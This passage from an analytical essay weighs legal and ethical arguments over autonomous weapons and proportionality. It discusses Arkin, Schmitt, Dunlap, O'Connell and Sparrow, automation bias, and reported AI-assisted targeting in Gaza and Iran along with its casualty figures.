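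Their treatment of proportionality begins with collateral damage estimation, a method American forces already use. Analysts use a weapon's accuracy and blast, the construction of nearby buildings, and the chance that people are inside to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. Schmitt sees no reason why a machine could not do this about as reliably. The estimate determines how senior an officer must approve the strike. That officer still has to judge the military advantage, so the estimate alone does not settle whether the strike is lawful.

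The military advantage of destroying a target changes over the course of a war. Destroying a command post, for example, matters more early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat. Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that machines would soon assess this well by themselves, so they suggested setting a maximum number of expected civilian casualties for each type of target. In intense fighting, they thought, a limit of one civilian casualty for a tank would generally be reasonable. The software might raise that limit for a tank in a large formation, or for one heading towards the front. A commander who thought that even one death would be too many would not send a weapon with a fixed limit of one.

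People therefore still make the value judgments, but they make them earlier, when they program the weapon and decide where to send it. Schmitt and Thurnher warn that the longer a weapon operates after anyone last adjusted its settings, the more likely it is to meet something its commander did not foresee, and the harder it is to defend his decision to use it. For example, a drone that searches a valley for two hours might still be using the morning's estimate of who is at home.

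### Three different promises

| | Arkin | Schmitt | Dunlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Robots could eventually obey the law better than soldiers | Existing law can control these weapons, so a ban is premature | Existing law is sufficient if armies test the weapons properly |
| Evidence | A troop survey, past atrocities and a simulated prototype | Treaties, customary law and past incidents | Professional experience and expert opinion |
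| Safeguard | Software that blocks unlawful attacks | Limits that people set before launch or by remote control | Careful design and repeated testing |
| Who weighs civilian harm against military advantage? | Software, using values that people have encoded | People, mostly in advance | A machine that has matched a reasonable commander in tests |

Dunlap expects more of the machine's judgment than Schmitt does. Schmitt wants it to stay within limits that people have chosen. Dunlap's test is that a system be at least as good as a person at judging proportionality, which implies that the machine would make that judgment. But he offered no design or test results.

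Arkin and Dunlap also have different machines in mind. Dunlap's are neural networks that learn. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* reports that Arkin objects to using such networks for moral decisions because operators can't reliably predict their behaviour and the robot can't explain its choices. Dunlap therefore can't simply adopt Arkin's results. Engineers could combine the two approaches by having a network identify the target and a governor outside the network apply the rules, but if the network misidentified the target, the governor wouldn't catch the error.

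Schmitt and Dunlap both rely on the duty to take precautions. Dunlap expects it to require commanders to use autonomous weapons one day, while Schmitt mainly presents it as a restraint on their use. In his view, a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would achieve the same result with less civilian harm and without much risk to its operator. He adds that a ban on autonomous weapons could hurt civilians, because a commander could then lawfully use a crewed weapon that was more harmful than the prohibited robot. This is the best argument the three men share, but it holds only if robots safer than the crewed weapons exist.

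### Can a machine judge what is excessive?

Critics of Arkin distinguish choosing the bomb that will do the least damage from deciding whether the target is worth any civilian deaths at all. The first is comparatively easy, and Arkin's governor does it sensibly by searching through weapons and aiming points. The second is hard because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so somebody has to give the governor a value for the target.

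Schmitt and Thurnher's ceiling on expected civilian harm can fail even when every estimate is correct. The weapon might find an enemy tank with a seized engine, abandoned beside a road, with a child playing next to it. The expected harm of one death would be within the ceiling, but destroying the tank would bring almost no military advantage, so the attack would be excessive. A decent officer would see this at once. Programmers could add a rule for broken-down tanks, but they would have to anticipate that case and every other circumstance that makes a target less valuable.

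The philosopher Robert Sparrow develops this point about context in *Robots and Respect* (2016), arguing that weighing an attack requires an understanding of the wider campaign, which a robot's sensors cannot supply. He accepts that autonomous targeting has a stronger case in restricted settings than most critics allow, though he thinks it fails to respect the people it kills. Sparrow has also argued that robots may fail to recognise surrender. He thinks this matters more for a weapon that hunts for hours than for one that strikes soon after launch, when the enemy would have little time to surrender anyway.

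Trabucco and Heller reply that recognising surrender requires little sensitivity to context, because a machine only has to detect clear signals such as a white flag or raised hands. That is plausible for a soldier standing in the open, but the crew of a tank or a crippled ship may signal surrender less clearly. The reply also does not address Sparrow's point about the wider campaign.

In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey writes about decision-support systems, but her main example closely resembles Schmitt's ceiling. Some armies set a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer may approve a strike without going to a superior. Dorsey argues that officers can come to rely on this number instead of making the case-by-case judgment that the law requires. An officer who sees a low estimate may stick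 to it even when new information suggests a higher one, and may lose the habit of judging for himself.

Her note is mostly a legal and conceptual argument, and it does not measure how often officers make these mistakes. She also says AI tools can sometimes help protect civilians. Still, her objection is stronger against an autonomous weapon than against the software she discusses, because a weapon that has only a ceiling will carry out a strike that falls below it, whereas an officer can reject that strike.

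Schmitt's general answer is that the law requires reasonableness, not perfection, and that soldiers under pressure also overlook things. That is fair, but it doesn't excuse the mistake in the abandoned-tank case, which a person could easily avoid. A better answer is to set the limit on expected civilian harm at zero. If a weapon attacks only when no civilian harm is predicted, it doesn't have to make a value judgment about how much harm is acceptable. The prediction must still be correct, and the weapon would be of little use in a town. But it could operate far out at sea or in empty desert, where Schmitt's legal argument is strongest.

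Trabucco and Heller propose to settle the broader comparison by experiment. They complain that both sides argue about the limits of machines and ignore the limits of soldiers. For each legal rule, they would list the mental tasks that compliance requires, then assess how well machines and soldiers perform each task now and how much both might improve. The results would show where machines or soldiers are likely to do better.

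They illustrate this with a case from Afghanistan. American soldiers saw people cutting grass with sickles in an area where insurgents had attacked before. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns, and mistook the women for men because the women were using their headscarves to carry the grass instead of wearing them. The soldiers opened fire, killing one person and wounding four. To avoid the mistake, the soldiers would have had to recognise the civilian clothes, the absence of military insignia, the work being done and the tools. Researchers can test each of these. Experiments by Jessica Witt and James Brockmole suggest that soldiers do badly partly because people holding a gun are more likely to see a gun in someone else's hand.

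The proposal is sensible, but Trabucco and Heller overestimate the machines. They say that an expectation of finding the enemy will not cause a machine to mistake civilians for fighters. But a network trained mostly on pictures of armed men in fields may make that mistake. They also cite a security scanner that identifies weapons on people walking through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy. Suppose a drone were 95% accurate with both armed and unarmed people in a district where 20 of 1,000 people are armed. It would correctly flag 19 people and wrongly flag 49, so most of its alarms would be false. Even the people it correctly flagged as armed could include civilians, such as farmers with rifles.

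Their article works through distinction only. Proportionality is harder to test this way because it mixes predictions with a value judgment. Researchers could compare a machine's casualty estimates, and perhaps its estimates of military advantage, with what happened, but they have no correct answers against which to check its judgment of what is "excessive". They could use the judgment of experienced commanders instead, which is roughly what Dunlap's standard calls for. But in a study published in 2020, Daniel Statman and colleagues put simple scenarios to academic experts and military officers, and the answers varied widely. If one competent officer would accept two civilian deaths and another would accept twenty, a machine that accepts fifteen is "at least as good" as the second, and Dunlap's test does not specify which officer it has to match.

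## What do critics answer, and what do recent wars show?

Mary Ellen O'Connell would want to ban autonomous weapons even if they could judge proportionality as well as the most careful officer. In the Washington lecture that Dunlap answered, she conceded that treaty law does not necessarily prohibit them. She relied instead on natural law, meaning moral principles that bind states whether or not they have agreed to them. For her, these include the right to life and the Martens Clause, which appeals to public conscience. Schmitt thinks that appeal matters only where treaties leave a gap.

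O'Connell told the Brookings audience that such a principle binds states once there is a global trend in its favour, and she thought there was one. She cited the twenty-two states that backed a ban, an appeal to governments from the founders and heads of 126 robotics and AI companies, and the dislike of killer robots among everyone's friends and family. This is good evidence of unease, but the states building the weapons were not part of the trend, and it is odd for an unchanging moral law to depend on one. She also expected governments to adopt a protocol or a declaration on human control that November, but they adopted neither.

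Five years later, O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, challenged the claim that machines would follow the law more closely than people. She argued that a robot that opens fire across a border in peacetime may start an unlawful war, however carefully it picks its targets. A weapon that keeps learning is also unpredictable. One sent against ISIS might "learn" to attack Iranian protesters, because Iran's government calls them terrorists too. Both dangers are real, but an army could reduce them by freezing the software before launch and keeping the weapon away from tense borders.

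Her last objection is that machines have no conscience and engineers cannot give them one. She compares killing by machine to the automated slaughter of cattle. She writes that even a psychologically damaged person who decides to kill respects the victim's dignity more than any machine could. This is hard to accept, because the snipers who shot civilians in Sarajevo under Galić's command were human, and it is unclear how their victims benefited from being killed by people rather than machines.

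### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow's version in *Robots and Respect* is more careful. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person and not merely as part of a situation to deal with. A soldier who shoots an armed man and spares the man's unarmed brother has judged each of them, but if a robot makes that choice, it seems that nobody has judged either man.

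Sparrow anticipates the reply that the robot is only a tool of the officer who launches it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at map coordinates doesn't know whom she will kill either. So he falls back on convention. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because people understand it as contempt for his humanity. Sparrow thinks most people already see sending a robot to kill in a similar way, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to the idea. He admits that relying on convention makes his case weaker than critics might like. Conventions also change, and if robots began sparing villagers whom soldiers would have shot, people might come to think it disrespectful to send the soldiers.

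He also rejects soldiers' actual record as the standard. An army can't excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that other armies kill three. He argues that we expect perfect compliance from soldiers because they are free to comply. This reasoning works for crimes and carelessness but less well for honest mistakes, which good intentions can't prevent.

Dunlap answered O'Connell's appeal to friends and family by asking what they would think if their daughter in the Army died doing a task that a machine could have done just as effectively, safely and ethically. He also asked what they would think if an enemy's autonomous weapon killed her because it reacted faster than she could, even though a weapon that could have defended her was possible.

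The first question assumes that a machine could kill just as ethically as a person, which O'Connell denies. A remote-controlled robot would also have saved the daughter. The second question is harder for O'Connell to answer, because a remote operator may also be too slow. She replied that the best way to protect troops is to send them into danger less often. That is sensible advice for a government, but it doesn't help a soldier who is already under attack.

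Heller, Trabucco's co-author, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the dignity objection applies to far more than robots. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet never sees the people it kills, and the victims of a missile can't tell whether a person or a program fired it. Anyone who rejects autonomous weapons on this ground should also reject much of modern artillery and air power. Some critics would accept that. Heller concedes that he can't refute someone who would ban a robot even if it saved civilian lives, because the disagreement is about basic values.

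Heller also challenges critics' picture of the human soldier. Human Rights Watch had described a frightened mother whose children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and said that a human would understand the scene. In Heller's version, the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die, the children are fifteen-year-old boys, and there is fighting all around, so he may well shoot them.

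Heller supports this with laboratory experiments. Joshua Correll and colleagues briefly showed people pictures of men holding guns or harmless objects such as phones, and participants mistakenly chose to shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. Kevin Fleming and colleagues found that American military cadets were more likely to mistake a tool for a gun after seeing the face of a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress. Heller describes Correll's participants as police officers, but the 2002 experiments he cites tested students and other civilians. When Correll's team tested officers in 2007, their reaction times showed a similar bias, but the bias had less effect on their decisions to shoot. Training seems to help, so soldiers may do somewhat better than Heller suggests.

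Soldiers' mistakes don't prove that machines would make fewer. Heller predicts that it is "only a matter of time" before machines do better. But he finds one objection persuasive. If machines make war less bloody, governments may start more wars, and total deaths could rise even if each battle killed fewer people.

### Fewer errors, more wrongful strikes

The same thing can happen within a single war. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes, and 10 of them (10%) wrongly hit people or buildings that are not lawful targets. New software halves the error rate to 5% but finds enough targets for 400 strikes, so the number of wrongful strikes rises to 20. The error rate would have to fall to 2.5% to keep the number of wrongful strikes at 10. Lawful strikes kill civilians too. If each lawful strike kills two bystanders, the original 90 kill 180 bystanders and the new 380 kill 760.

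This depends on what the air force would have done without the software. If it would have struck the same 400 targets anyway, only more slowly, the software cuts wrongful strikes from 40 to 20. A faster campaign might also end the war sooner.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, calls it an open question whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without targeting software. But he worries about how many more targets the software can find. He suggests that analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while a program could find 50 in a day. The law doesn't require an army to attack every lawful target, and armies hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't find or hit everything. Software weakens that last limit, so destruction can grow without anyone breaking the law.

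Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes how an American pilot, Houston Cantwell, showed more restraint than the law required. In 2010 he was escorting a convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. By his account, the law and his orders allowed him to bomb them. He held off because he feared for the civilians nearby and could see that the enemy fire was doing little damage, and a gunship destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later. A weapon set to attack whenever the law allows would have bombed the buildings. That would not be a failure under Dunlap's test, which concerns only compliance with the law.

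Speed can also make each strike less accurate. Critics warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when there are signs that it is wrong. An officer who has watched a program get a hundred names right has little reason to examine the next one closely, especially with two hundred more to get through. If he approves every name, his review catches none of the program's errors.

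There is less evidence of automation bias in targeting than the warnings suggest. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran an experiment in which people decided whether to approve strikes. Participants were more willing to approve when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the expected civilian harm was high. Giving them more detail removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias. But this is only one study, and an experiment can't easily reproduce weeks of working through a list of targets during a war.

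### Gaza

The best-known list came from Lavender, an Israeli program that identified people in Gaza with suspected links to armed groups. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often checking only that the target was male, although they knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) relies on the same reporting, so it is not independent confirmation. The Israeli military says human analysts make the final decisions and comply with the law.

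Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Twenty officers could have spent 20 minutes on each name and finished in 77 eight-hour days. Some targets would have moved by then, but a review could be much longer than 20 seconds and still much shorter than 20 minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't excuse missing precautions by pointing to time pressure it created. That seems right, and it applies equally to an army that rushes without using a computer.

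People chose how many civilian deaths to accept, and that decision may have mattered more. Israel raised the limit from one to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative, according to a Washington Post investigation described in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Suppose, for example, that 100 strikes each kill three bystanders, and 10 of the 100 intended targets are themselves civilians. The total is 310 civilian deaths. Halving the program's error rate would save five people if the number of strikes stayed the same, while limiting bystander deaths to one per strike would save 200.

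The effects of software and policy can't be separated completely. The Post also found that Israel used AI to generate new targets after it had exhausted its prewar list. Without those targets, Israel might have carried out fewer strikes under the looser limit. Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths, but the count doesn't separate civilians from fighters and can't show how many people died because of Lavender.

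### Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed on the 40th day. Human Rights Watch cites reports that American forces used Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, together with Anthropic's Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Shoker and Dorsey report in *Testing the Limits* that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

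They also write that the United States credits AI with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), which Dorsey also co-wrote, puts the figure at 1,000 an hour. The software would have produced more than 900,000 targets in 38 days at that rate, so it could only describe a short burst. Neither article says how long officers spent reviewing each target in Iran.

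The death counts differ widely. Hengaw's *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026) puts the civilian share of the dead at 13.5%. HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression* gives minimum figures of 3,636 dead and 1,701 civilians, a share of 47%, with another 714 people whose status is unknown. The campaign looks far more precise in Hengaw's figures than in HRANA's, so its defenders and critics could each cite a count that supports them. *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran*, from the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, gives a range of 1,030 to 2,362 civilian deaths. It attributes the uncertainty to an internet blackout, restrictions on journalists, and the condition of the bodies, about 40% of which could not be identified at first.

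Shoker and Dorsey compare the pace of the bombing to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which reportedly killed an average of 300 civilians a day. HRANA's figure for Iran works out to about 43 a day. The lower rate may not reflect progress, because the Iraq campaign included a ground invasion and HRANA's count is a minimum. None of these totals separates strikes that used AI from strikes that didn't, so they can't show whether the software reduced or increased civilian deaths.

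On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* calls it a likely American strike and says that, five months later, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released the findings of its investigation. The Lieber Institute article suggests that outdated data "may be part of the cause". That does not establish that AI selected the school, because an old record, like the month-old photograph in the warehouse example, can mislead a human analyst just as easily.

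### Software that looks for civilians

Software might also catch outdated records. One Palantir tool searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always checks the global No Strike List of protected sites, and users can add other sources. Because that list can be out of date, another Palantir program can scan recent photographs, social media posts and aid workers' reports for signs of civilians. An officer then confirms or rejects those signs.

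This is a sensible use of AI, but Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a demonstration and gives no measured results. The user also chooses how wide an area to search and which extra sources to include, so a careless army could make the check nearly useless. David Deptula, a retired general who likes these tools, told the magazine that they would not apply to striking a Chinese invasion force or leaders in remote bunkers. He expects thousands of targets a day in such a war, which is when a quick check for civilians would be most useful.

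The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed a layer of civilian information for Maven and an AI assistant, which it said cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this, and that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate. Civilians benefit if officers use the time saved to check more buildings, but perhaps not if they use it to approve more strikes.

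*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in December 2025, defends autonomous weapons even when they make predictable mistakes. In its hypothetical case, an enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilians inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. An autonomous drone would shoot the soldiers, but it would probably also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. Assuming that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate, the article argues that the attacker must use the drone, since both weapons are aimed at the command centre and the drone would do less harm.

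If a bomb and the drone really are the only two options, the drone is better. The legal argument for it is less secure, because a bomb kills a cleaner who happens to be near the target, while the drone selects her and shoots her. The article's response is that a drone makes no decisions and only carries out the attacker's choice to strike the building. That is more convincing for a command centre than for a street, where there is no single military objective and the attack consists entirely of the drone selecting people to shoot. A commander should also consider other options, such as striking at night or having a person confirm each shot.

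None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison of the mistakes soldiers and a machine make when given the same targets. Shereshevsky's experiment tested whose information people would act on, and the Army exercise measured speed. The casualty figures for the command centre are hypothetical.

The Pentagon has cut the staff best placed to investigate. Citing its own report to Congress, Shoker and Dorsey write that the Civilian Protection Center shrank from roughly 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The administration has sought to close the center, but Congress would have to change the law first. During the Iran war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers. In Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, a former member of the center's staff writes that the Pentagon's 2026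 AI budget of more than $13 billion appears to include no dedicated funding for AI that protects civilians.

Dunlap's argument depends on a military that wants to know whether a weapon is lawful and will keep it out of service if it isn't. Cutting the people who study civilian harm will make it harder for the Pentagon to learn whether its AI reduces that harm. The cuts do not prove that the Pentagon has stopped testing its weapons, since other people do most of that work.

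Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 raised the same issue. The company refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying the models were not yet reliable enough, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for "all lawful purposes". Dunlap's argument depends both on existing law setting the limits on military AI and on militaries using AI only where it is reliable.
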